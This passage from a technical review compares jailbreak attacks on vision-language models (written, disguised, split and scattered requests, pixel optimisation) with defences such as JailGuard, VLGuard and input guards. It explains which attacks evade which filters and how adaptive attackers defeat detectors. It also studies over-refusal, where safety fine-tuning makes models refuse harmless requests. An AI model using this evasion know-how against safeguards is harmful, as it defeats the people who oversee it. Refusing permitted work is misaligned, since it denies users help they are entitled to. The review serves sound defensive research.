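The blank-image results suggest why. On InstructBLIP, the attack succeeded 38% of the time and a blank image only 10.5%, so the pixel changes were probably responsible for most of the harmful answers. Rotating the image could disrupt those changes. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack worked no better than a blank image, so there was little for rotation to disrupt. This supports the argument that optimisation-based attacks are fragile, but also shows that JailGuard offers little protection when a model would answer the harmful request without any attack. A comparison of six models cannot establish the cause, and Qwen-VL fits the pattern less well, since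 JailGuard's flags on that model fell somewhat more often on failed attempts.

Weng and colleagues tested JailGuard only with random rotation, which they chose because it had a high detection rate in the original paper. They left out the blurring and posterisation in JailGuard's default mix, so the benchmark may underestimate what input mutation can do. However, no alteration of the image would make LLaVA-1.5 refuse a request that it also answers when the image is blank.

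### Disguised, split and scattered requests

MMJ-Bench leaves out the encoded-image attacks that now matter most for capable models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that includes some of them, with 13 attacks, 15 defences and requests from 50 categories of harm. It divides defences into off-model defences, which inspect or change the model's input or output, and on-model defences, which change the model's weights or intervene as it writes an answer.

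This division differs from the one between proactive and reactive defences. VLGuard and CoCa are both on-model, but VLGuard is proactive and CoCa is reactive. CoCa compares the scores the model gives to possible next tokens with and without a safety instruction, then uses the difference to steer the answer.

Success is harder to achieve in this benchmark than in MMJ-Bench. A judge scores the harmfulness of an answer (H) from 1 to 10, how well it fulfils the request (A) from 1 to 5 and its level of detail (D) from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if

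H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

A harmful but vague answer does not count as a success. By this standard, ImgJP succeeded 15% of the time on MiniGPT-4 13B, compared with 60% in MMJ-Bench, which used a classifier to judge success. The two benchmarks also used different requests, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Jia and colleagues tested the defences on four attacks. FigStep writes the request in the image. MML disguises it in a form the model has to decode. HIMRD splits it between image and text, and CS-DJ scatters it across an image full of distracting pictures. The last two don't always use a code, but they belong with encoded-image attacks because no single part shows the whole request.

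The table gives attack success rates for 13 off-model defences on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024.

| Defence | What it does | Written (FigStep) | Disguised (MML) | Split (HIMRD) | Scattered (CS-DJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 23.0% |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a fixed safety instruction | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| UniGuard | Cleans the input | 6.3% | 49.5% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
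| DPS | Uses partial views of the image | 3.1% | 42.1% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| ECSO | Replaces the image with a caption if needed | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| JailGuard | Compares answers to altered copies | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| CIDER | Compares image and text | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Classifies the input | 8.5% | 55.6% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| LlavaGuard | Classifies the input | 9.2% | 56.3% | 12.1% | 21.4% |
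| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies the input | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% | 21.6% |
| QGuard | Asks safety questions about the input | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 18.7% |
| MLLM-Protector | Detects and rewrites harmful answers | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifies the answer | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| ShieldLM | Classifies the answer | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% | 21.1% |

Disguised requests were the hardest for most defences to stop. JailGuard and CIDER hardly affected them, probably because the attack does not rely on small pixel changes and the model can still decode the request from an altered copy. The same two defences cut the success rate of scattered requests from 23% to about 3%, perhaps because rotating or denoising a crowded image changes how the model or the encoder processes it. Jia and colleagues did not test harmless images with a similar layout, so the two defences might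 also flag many ordinary collages.

Checking the answer should help with disguised requests, because an answer can be plainly harmful even when the request is not. MLLM-Protector reduced the success rate of these requests to 0.3%, and Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 20%. ShieldLM made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues describe ShieldLM's results as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but their table shows 56.3% for disguised requests. An answer filter evidently has to recognise the form the harmful answer takes.

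No defence was best against every type of attack. QGuard stopped almost all the disguised requests but only about a fifth of the scattered ones that would have succeeded, while JailGuard and CIDER were stronger against scattered requests than disguised ones. QGuard's protection against disguised requests would be less useful if it also blocked most harmless puzzles and coded messages, but the published defence results do not include this information.

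### What OmniSafeBench-MM leaves open about fine-tuning

Jia and colleagues tested VLGuard on LLaVA-1.5, not GPT-4o. It reduced the success rate of FigStep from 15.5% to zero and of split requests from 20.2% to 1.2%. CoCa did slightly better on split requests, which succeeded 0.3% of the time. These results agree with VLGuard's strong performance on LLaVA-1.5 in MMJ-Bench.

The results provide almost no evidence about disguised or scattered requests, because even without a defence LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only 0.7% of the disguised requests and none of the scattered ones. The model probably could not decipher most of them. VLGuard increased the success rate of disguised requests by less than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning can create new weaknesses, but an increase this small could just as plausibly be due to chance.

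More capable models can be more vulnerable to disguised requests even when they are better at refusing written ones. FigStep, which uses written requests, succeeded 44.5% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2 and 9.7% on GPT-4o. MML, which disguises them, succeeded 0.3% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2 and 56.6% on GPT-4o. Testing fine-tuning on a model that cannot decode the disguised request therefore does not show how well the fine-tuning would work on a model that can.

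However, these attacks do not always succeed against capable models. MML succeeded about half the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, but only 15.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. All four models were current in 2025 and had received some safety training. The benchmark does not show which part of that training, or which filters around the models, produced the difference.

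Jia and colleagues ran none of the defences in these tables against attacks that mainly use computed pixel changes. They tested five such attacks, some of which also changed the text, but only on an undefended MiniGPT-4. The two benchmarks therefore complement each other, with MMJ-Bench covering computed pixel changes and OmniSafeBench-MM covering encoded requests. FigStep is the only attack used to test defences in both.

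### Guards that cannot read the request

Many services place a guard, a separate AI classifier, in front of a VLM to block unsafe requests. *Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026) tested how well guards handle requests in unfamiliar forms. Zhang and colleagues presented 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways, five as encoded text and six as images. They tested five guards, four of which could read only text, and two target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

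When a harmful request appears only in the image, a text-only guard receives just the harmless text beside it. The four text-only guards therefore blocked none of these requests until they were given a transcript, which raised their block rates by 69 to 84 percentage points. A transcript added only 17 points for GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images itself.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the target VLM to restate each transcribed request in plain language before passing it to the guard. This step can lose information. When a request was scattered across a grid of pictures, the transcript contained most of the words, but the restatement did not put the pieces back together. WildGuard blocked 29% of these attacks when it read only the restatement, and 84% when it also read the transcript.

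Their main measure assumes that an attacker can try all eleven forms of a request. Let B be the set of requests and sₐ(b) equal 1 if attack a works on request b, and 0 if it does not. The success rate is then

ASR = (1/|B|) Σ_b maxₐ sₐ(b)

A request counts as a success if at least one of the eleven attacks works on it. Suppose each attack works on eight of 100 requests. The average success rate is 8%, but if every attack works on different requests, someone who tries them all succeeds on 88%. In the actual tests, such an attacker's success rate was about four times the average.

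The table shows this stricter success rate on Qwen2.5-VL, which was 89% with no guard. The last column shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the whole system refused when the guard read both the restatement and the transcript. The model itself refused about 26% of these requests.

| Guard | Guard alone | Reads the restatement | Reads both | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
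| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 62% |

Giving the guards more to read made them more effective, but attackers could still succeed with at least 43% of the requests. For text-based attacks, "both" means the restatement and the original encoded text, since there is no image to transcribe. The most successful remaining attack hides a request in computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but 21% after restatement, which explains why restating made its overall result worse.

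ECSO left 27.5% of disguised requests successful in the GPT-4o test, but 86% on Qwen2.5-VL under the stricter measure. The difference reflects the larger choice of attacks in the second test, as well as the different model and judge. The averages in MMJ-Bench have a similar problem, because every undefended model was vulnerable to at least one attack and an attacker would drop the attacks that fail.

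### Where each type of defence fails

The table combines results from the two benchmarks, the guard experiments and the earlier test by Yin and colleagues. It covers only jailbreaks, since neither benchmark tests whether these defences stop an image from making a model give a false description. "Remaining" means the attack success rate with the defence in place. The encoded-image column includes split and scattered requests.

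| Type of defence | Optimisation-based | Generation-based | Encoded-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning (VLGuard) | 1–4% remaining with images made for other models or by querying the original; ImgJP 88% when computed on the fine-tuned LLaVA-7B | None remaining on LLaVA; FigStep 33% on Qwen-VL | Split requests 1% on LLaVA-1.5; no useful test of disguised or scattered ones |
| Protective prompt (AdaShield) | Not tested | 1–3% remaining with the adaptive version; the fixed version made Hades more successful on Qwen-VL | Fixed version only: split 1%, scattered 9%, disguised 38% |
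| Input mutation (JailGuard) | 20–27% remaining; weak where a blank image works as well as the attack | 12–16% remaining; almost no effect on FigStep with GPT-4o | Scattered 3%; almost no effect on disguised requests |
| Consistency check (CIDER) | 3–12% remaining; AttackVLM not tested | Almost no effect on FigStep with GPT-4o; MM-SafetyBench and Hades not tested | Scattered 3%; almost no effect on disguised requests |
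| Text-only guard with a transcript | Not tested; pixel changes leave no text to transcribe | Blocks most written requests, but none without a transcript | WildGuard blocks 84% of scattered requests if it reads the transcript, 29% if it reads only a restatement |

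## Does safety fine-tuning carry over to unfamiliar images?

Fine-tuning LLaVA on VLGuard reduced the success rate of several attacks to zero, including some that were not in the training data. The model may have learned to recognise harm, in which case it should refuse harmful requests in any form and still answer harmless ones, or it may have learned only to refuse inputs that resemble the harmful training examples. A benchmark containing only attacks cannot show which it learned, because a model that refused everything would also reduce the success rate to zero. Harmless inputs that look dangerous and harmful inputs that look ordinary are better tests.

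### Why attack and defence both look easy

*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) examines why VLMs that are easy to attack also seem easy to defend. FigStep attacks succeeded 32% to 66% of the time on six open VLMs released between late 2023 and August 2024, and some of the models wrote hateful captions when asked only to describe a picture. Yet simple defences such as VLGuard and AdaShield cut the attack success rate to zero on some models.

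They argue that the attacks work because an image is present, not because the language model forgot something in training. They compared the internal features of safe and unsafe instructions in three VLMs and their underlying language models. The language models separated the two kinds clearly, and the VLMs mostly did so with text alone, but the separation largely disappeared when an image accompanied the text. This fits the survey by Ye and colleagues, who report that VLMs often become safe again without the image.

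The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. For inputs with images, Guo and colleagues averaged the features of all text and image tokens, and VLGuard pairs the same picture with a safe instruction in one input and an unsafe one in another. The picture usually contributes far more tokens than the instruction, so the averages for the two inputs could be close even if the model distinguished the instructions well.

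To explain why defence looks easy, Guo and colleagues tested the defended models on harmless inputs. They asked the models to caption VLGuard's safe images and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions rewritten to remove the harm. Models defended by VLGuard or AdaShield often refused both, which Guo and colleagues call over-prudence. Some of the rewritten questions make little sense without their original picture, so the increase in refusals matters more than the rate. In their account, the defences carry over to new attacks but also make the models refuse harmless requests.

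### When the judges disagree

Guo and colleagues also doubt the measurements. They compared a rule that looks for refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Most values were negative or close to zero. Lopsided data may partly explain this. If two judges each independently labelled 95% of answers harmful, they would agree on 90.5% of them, but kappa would still be zero.

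Another experiment shows more directly how a keyword rule can count answers as refusals. The researchers told three VLMs to answer every question and then apologise. FigStep's measured success rate fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet, which contains only ordinary questions, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, although InternVL2 lost only a little accuracy. This problem does not explain VLGuard's zeros on LLaVA, because Weng and colleagues also found them with a classifier that assesses the whole answer.

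### Checking the request with a language model

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy, LLM-Pipeline, that leaves the VLM unchanged. A separate language model checks the user's text, sometimes with a caption of the image, and the request reaches the VLM only if that model classifies it as safe.

VLSafe pairs harmful questions with ordinary photographs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, only 0.7% of these requests got through. For FigStep, 26.2% got through, or 7.6% when the detector's instructions named the type of harm to look for. The detector presumably received the FigStep requests as text, whereas a real attack would show them only in the picture.

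The method did much worse when the harm depended on the image. The same detector let through 79.6% of VLGuard's unsafe instructions about safe images. Adding a caption reduced this to 71.7%, and adding a caption and naming the type of harm reduced it to 31.0%. Some of the requests that got through seemed to pose little danger, so VLGuard's labels may account for part of the failure.

On harmless VLGuard questions, LLaVA-1.5 remained more helpful with LLM-Pipeline than after post-hoc fine-tuning, and GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's answers as noticeably worse than before. Zong and colleagues had found no such loss, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some jailbreak benchmarks require little understanding of images, since a model can do well on them without seeing the picture. They do not claim to have built a better defence.

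### Cues in the wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned model may be recognising a request's opening word instead of harm. They counted the opening words in VLGuard and found that one common question word begins more than 80% of the harmless requests, while another opening word occurs only in harmful ones. Neither word is related to danger, but both predict the desired answer, so training encourages the model to rely on them.

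To test this, Chen and colleagues reworded harmful requests to open like harmless ones, and vice versa. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test data. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
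| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The same learned pattern therefore leads models both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Each harmful request had three reworded versions, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. Even with only one version per request, 25% of attacks succeeded against the mixed model. Rewordings without the cue had little effect, so extra attempts alone do not explain the increase.

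Over-refusal also appeared when the questions came from a different source and were not reworded. On SPA-VL, another safety dataset, mixed fine-tuning reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 46% to 14% but raised the refusal rate for harmless ones from 15% to 69%.

Unlearning avoids the cue, Chen and colleagues argue, because it does not train the model to attach a refusal to each harmful request. NPO makes the model's behaviour on unsafe examples diverge from that of the original model. RMU scrambles the model's internal features for those examples by minimising

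ℓ = E‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) stands for the features of an unsafe example x, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Both methods also train on harmless examples to preserve ordinary ability.

After RMU, 94% of the model's responses to harmful requests were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals. This makes its low refusal rate on harmless questions harder to interpret, because irrelevant answers would not count as refusals there either. Accuracy on four ordinary image-question tests fell by less than two percentage points, so irrelevant answers to harmless questions cannot be widespread, but those tests did not use the misleading openings. Unlearning is also sensitive to an image's appearance, since restyled written images undid much of its effect in the tests by Balaji and colleagues.

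### Cues in the picture

Images can also become cues for fine-tuned models. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* tested VLGuard-tuned models on the same harmless instructions with a relevant image, a blank white image or no image.

| Model after VLGuard | Refuses with relevant image | Refuses with white image | Refuses with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
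| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.5% | 48.7% | 38.0% |

Both models refused most often when they received a white image, which contains nothing harmful to recognise. For Qwen2-VL, the presence of any image seems to have become a reason to refuse. The effect was smaller for InternVL2.5, which refused many of the instructions even when they were given as text alone. The paper suggests that the cause may be VLGuard's training answers, most of which are simple refusals that begin with the same apology.

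The problem was worse when questions included several images. On a general multi-image test unrelated to safety, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 45.8% after VLGuard training, and most of the failed answers began with an apology.

Harmful images also appear in legitimate requests, such as a request for an article condemning the violence shown in a photograph. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, paired harmless instructions with harmful images and found that models tended either to refuse outright or to produce dangerous content. VLGuard is poorly suited to teaching responses between these extremes, because its training data pairs every unsafe image with a refusal.

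### Harm that depends on image and text together

Some requests are dangerous only with a particular image. MSSBench tests such cases by pairing the same innocent question with two pictures, one that makes an ordinary answer safe and one that makes it dangerous. The model should help in the safe situation and give a warning in the dangerous one. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

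| Model and training | Correct in safe situations | Correct in dangerous situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2% | 5.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | 64.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard with reasoned answers | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

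A model that ignored the picture would average about 50%, no matter how often it refused. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* attributes VLGuard's success in dangerous situations to indiscriminate refusal, but the averages suggest the tuned models also learned to tell some of the situations apart.

MIRage fine-tunes a model on the paper's own multi-image reasoning data. On MSSBench, the MIRage model refused far fewer safe requests than the VLGuard model but missed more dangerous ones, and its average score was only two points higher.

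MIRage did much better on the paper's test of two-image requests, where neutral text becomes harmful because of how the pictures relate. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom can together imply secret filming. On the synthetic cases, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 46% of the easier ones and 65% of the harder ones. InternVL2.5-8B gave harmful answers to 80–85% of the synthetic cases before MIRage training and fewer than 0.3% after it.

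This test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that warned about every pair of images would score perfectly. The same process generated its synthetic images and the training data. Two other results are better evidence of transfer. When the researchers removed privacy and self-harm from the training data, the model still handled both in testing. On SIUO, a separate set of requests in which harmless text and a harmless image are unsafe together, safe answers rose from 25% to 71%, compared with 64% for VLGuard with reasoned answers.

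Before fine-tuning, a model that refuses harmful requests in one task may not refuse them in another, even when the material is similar. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models refused 78% of harmful requests from one collection when asked to answer a question, but 9.7% when asked to locate something in the image. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%, though the training data covered the same subject matter as that collection.

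### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice a danger that depends on several facts. *Think in Safety* (2025) evaluated 11 multimodal reasoning models and found that most had become less safe, especially against jailbreaks. Safety declined less on tests of whether a model notices danger, and long reasoning sometimes helped. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on examples of safety-oriented reasoning, which improved both their resistance to jailbreaks and their ability to notice danger.

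*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with VLGuard and its own method on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. MOSSBench, in the last column, contains harmless requests paired with pictures that look sensitive.

| Training | FigStep answered safely | SIUO answered safely | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.3% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
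| Think-in-Safety | 98.4% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6% | 93.9% | 24.3% |

VLGuard gained eight points on FigStep, but the fine-tuned model refused almost all the harmless requests. On the 8B version, over-refusal rose from 21% to 95% with VLGuard and to 64% with Think-in-Safety. The original models were already fairly safe, so fine-tuning could do little to improve their safety but could still greatly increase over-refusal.

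SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts instead of training it to imitate model answers. For each training request, the model writes several responses, in which it must label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. Each response receives the reward

R = F × (0.5T + 0.5B)

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. T measures whether the labels are correct and is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. B is 1 only if that label is correct and the model then refuses or answers accordingly, so refusing a harmless request scores 0 for behaviour.

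SafeGRPO's training data include relabelled VLGuard examples, which suggests that VLGuard's pictures do not themselves cause the over-refusal. But Rong and colleagues also added 300 images of written requests, so the FigStep test did not use an entirely unfamiliar type of image.

### Ordinary conversations with several images

Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, report much less encouraging results on transfer. Each of their 195 test conversations has three or four user messages, with images that show a task's progress. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it. The board looks clean in the later picture, so the model has to use the earlier part of the conversation to recognise the contamination risk. The users have no bad intentions, and a flat refusal does not count as a safe response.

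| Training or method | Instruct: safe | Instruct: helpful | Thinking: safe | Thinking: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| VLGuard | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| MIRage data | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SafeGRPO | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| EchoSafe | 7.9% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |

"Instruct" and "Thinking" are two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, and only Thinking is a reasoning model. EchoSafe retrieves stored lessons about safety while the model is in use, rather than fine-tuning it.

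Training on the MIRage data had produced near-perfect scores on two-image requests, but it made both models worse on DailySafe. SafeGRPO's advantage over the untrained model also nearly disappeared, and this result is more credible because Rong worked on both papers. DailySafe does not measure resistance to attackers, but it shows that training on harmful requests does not necessarily teach a model to notice danger in an ordinary task.

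Larger current models did far better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both handled more than 92% of the conversations safely, although Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge. Of the 16 models tested, 14 improved when written descriptions replaced the images, so part of the difficulty is extracting the relevant facts from a picture. The two Qwen3-VL-8B models stayed below 10% even with descriptions.

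### Correcting the cues with better data

Defenders of fine-tuning can attribute these failures to VLGuard's small and lopsided data. If an opening word predicts refusal, a developer can add examples in which it does not. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to images. Its dataset of 53,101 requests includes 10,115 pairs with identical text, in which one image makes the request safe and the other makes it unsafe. The opening word therefore cannot predict which request in a pair should be refused.

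An image-editing model made one picture in each pair from the other. Wu and colleagues edited some images from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, so that traces of editing would not become a new cue. They then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one option over another. One part of the training compares better and worse responses to the same request. The other keeps the response fixed and compares the images:

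L = −log σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

Here q is the text, y the response, m the image that y suits and m′ the other image. The score r measures how strongly training has made the model favour the response, β controls the strength of the training, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is low if the model favours a refusal with the dangerous image and an answer with the safe one.

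The table gives average safety scores over eight benchmarks. All the preference-trained models started from the same fine-tuning on ContraSafe-VL, so the comparison is between preference datasets.

| Model | Original | Best other preference data | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |

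Existing preference data produced most of the safety gain, while the image pairs seem to matter more for avoiding needless refusals. When Wu and colleagues removed the image pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. Random crops of the original image did not adequately replace the edited images.

The amount of data mattered too. With 1,000 preference examples, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.9% for safety and refused 4.1% of harmless requests. With 20,000, safety rose to 95.9%, but over-refusal more than doubled to 8.9%. With the full dataset, over-refusal fell to 6.3% and safety rose to 96.9%. This supports the claim that broader data can correct excessive caution, although over-refusal fell only with a dataset many times larger than VLGuard.

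Two features of the evaluation favour ContraSafe-VL. First, the model used to judge safety in the tests also helped label the training data, as did a version of the model used to count refusals. Second, several benchmarks take images from the same sources as the training set, though almost no images appear in both. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of image than one would expect from the number of benchmarks.

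*One Anchor for All* (2026) offers some evidence of wider transfer. Its method adjusts only a small set of neurons that matter for safety across languages and input types. Training these neurons on English safety data also made attacks less successful on FigStep, on SPA-VL and in languages missing from the training data.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A decisive experiment would vary harm and appearance independently and measure how much each affects refusal. Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this experiment, with wording varied instead of appearance. The table shows how often the mixed VLGuard model refused, using one reworded version of each request.

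| | Opens like a harmless request | Opens like a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Harmful request | 70.1% | 99.8% |

The comparison is approximate because the 4.5% and 99.8% come from requests in their original wording, which usually but not always has the typical opening. On average, making a request harmful raised the refusal rate by about 37 percentage points, and changing the opening raised it by about 58. The model had learned something about harm, but it relied more on the opening. It refused harmless requests that had the opening associated with refusal more often than harmful requests that didn't.

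For images, the experiment would pair each question with a safe and a dangerous picture, and show every picture in both familiar and unfamiliar styles. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one with VLGuard's imbalances and one with matched pairs like those in ContraSafe-VL. They would then test both copies on styles found in neither training set, using judges that had not labelled the data. If fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise harm, the gap in refusals between dangerous and safe pictures should stay about the same in the new styles. If it mainly teaches the model to spot resemblance to its training images, the gap should shrink, because the model either answers dangerous requests or refuses safe ones.

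## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Researchers designed most of the attacks in MMJ-Bench and OmniSafeBench-MM to beat undefended models. A real attacker may have read the paper describing the defence, and can then look for an image that gets past both the model and the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using whatever the attacker can know about it. They consider it necessary for anyone proposing a new defence to attempt such an attack.

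### Why fixed attacks are a weak test

If there is no detector to evade, an optimisation-based attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x that solves

max over δ of G(x + δ)

where G measures how close the model comes to giving the answer the attacker wants. Against a detector with score D and threshold τ, the problem becomes

max over δ of G(x + δ), subject to D(x + δ) < τ

A test on fixed attacks shows that images made without regard to the defence tend to score above the detection threshold τ. It gives almost no evidence about whether an attacker who knows about the defence can find images that succeed and also stay below τ. The original attacker had no reason to avoid images that are fragile or unusually close to the request, so these traits may be by-products of the search that a successful attack doesn't need.

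In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested one detector that was an image classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When they attacked the defended model directly, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

### How the early image defences failed

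Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including that one. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but can't access the trained version. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. Six were significantly less effective than researchers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Two of the ten blurred or randomised the input, much as input mutation does now.

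Athalye and colleagues then tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which supposedly held against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that guide an attacker's search. If a defence makes the gradients random, missing or useless, an ordinary search fails, but the adversarial images still exist and a better search can find them. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the other partially.

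The table shows classification accuracy under attack for four of these defences. The first two rows give results on a large collection of photographs, and the others give results on a set of small images.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Original result | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (strongest) | Crops, compresses or rebuilds it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales it and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
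| PixelDefend | Moves it towards a more probable image | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | Converts each pixel value into a string of bits | 50% | 0% |

The input transformations included cropping with rescaling and reducing the number of shades per colour, which JailGuard also uses as mutators. The inventors of random resizing had said that an attack accounting for many more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and their images fooled the classifier ten times out of ten under new random choices.

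The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the original claims for either, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on the small images. But training on one type of pixel change gave little protection against others.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

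### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, detectors can withstand changes to an image at most twice as large as classifiers can. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying attacked images correctly.

Take a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. It is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same correct label or rejects. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

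1. Run the original classifier on the incoming image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search must find something, because x itself is within range and the original classifier accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds satisfies

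d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance between two images. The original classifier accepted x′, which lies within ε of x, so its label must be correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is intractable for a real neural network, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, but this also requires an impractical search.

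Researchers can use this result to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. On one standard set of small images, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% against changes of 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. In one case, the implied accuracy was 75% and the best known was 30%. He attributes the implausible claims mainly to a lack of adaptive tests, and notes that re-evaluations in 2017 and 2020 broke many of the detectors completely.

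### How far the proof applies to chatbots

Tramèr's proof assumes one correct label per image, whereas a VLM can answer a question in many acceptable ways. The step from detector to classifier still works if "the correct label" becomes "any answer that would be acceptable for the original image". The step from classifier to detector is harder to adapt because the detector rejects an image if a nearby one produces a different output, and free-text answers can differ in wording even when both are acceptable.

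The model must also behave acceptably on the unaltered image. LLaVA-1.5 answers many harmful requests that come with a blank image, so a detector that only looks for tampering does not meet this condition. The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality used above, and Tramèr points out that the size of an adversarial patch does not. The result mainly concerns optimisation-based attacks, because a harmful request in large printed letters is not a small change to an innocent picture.

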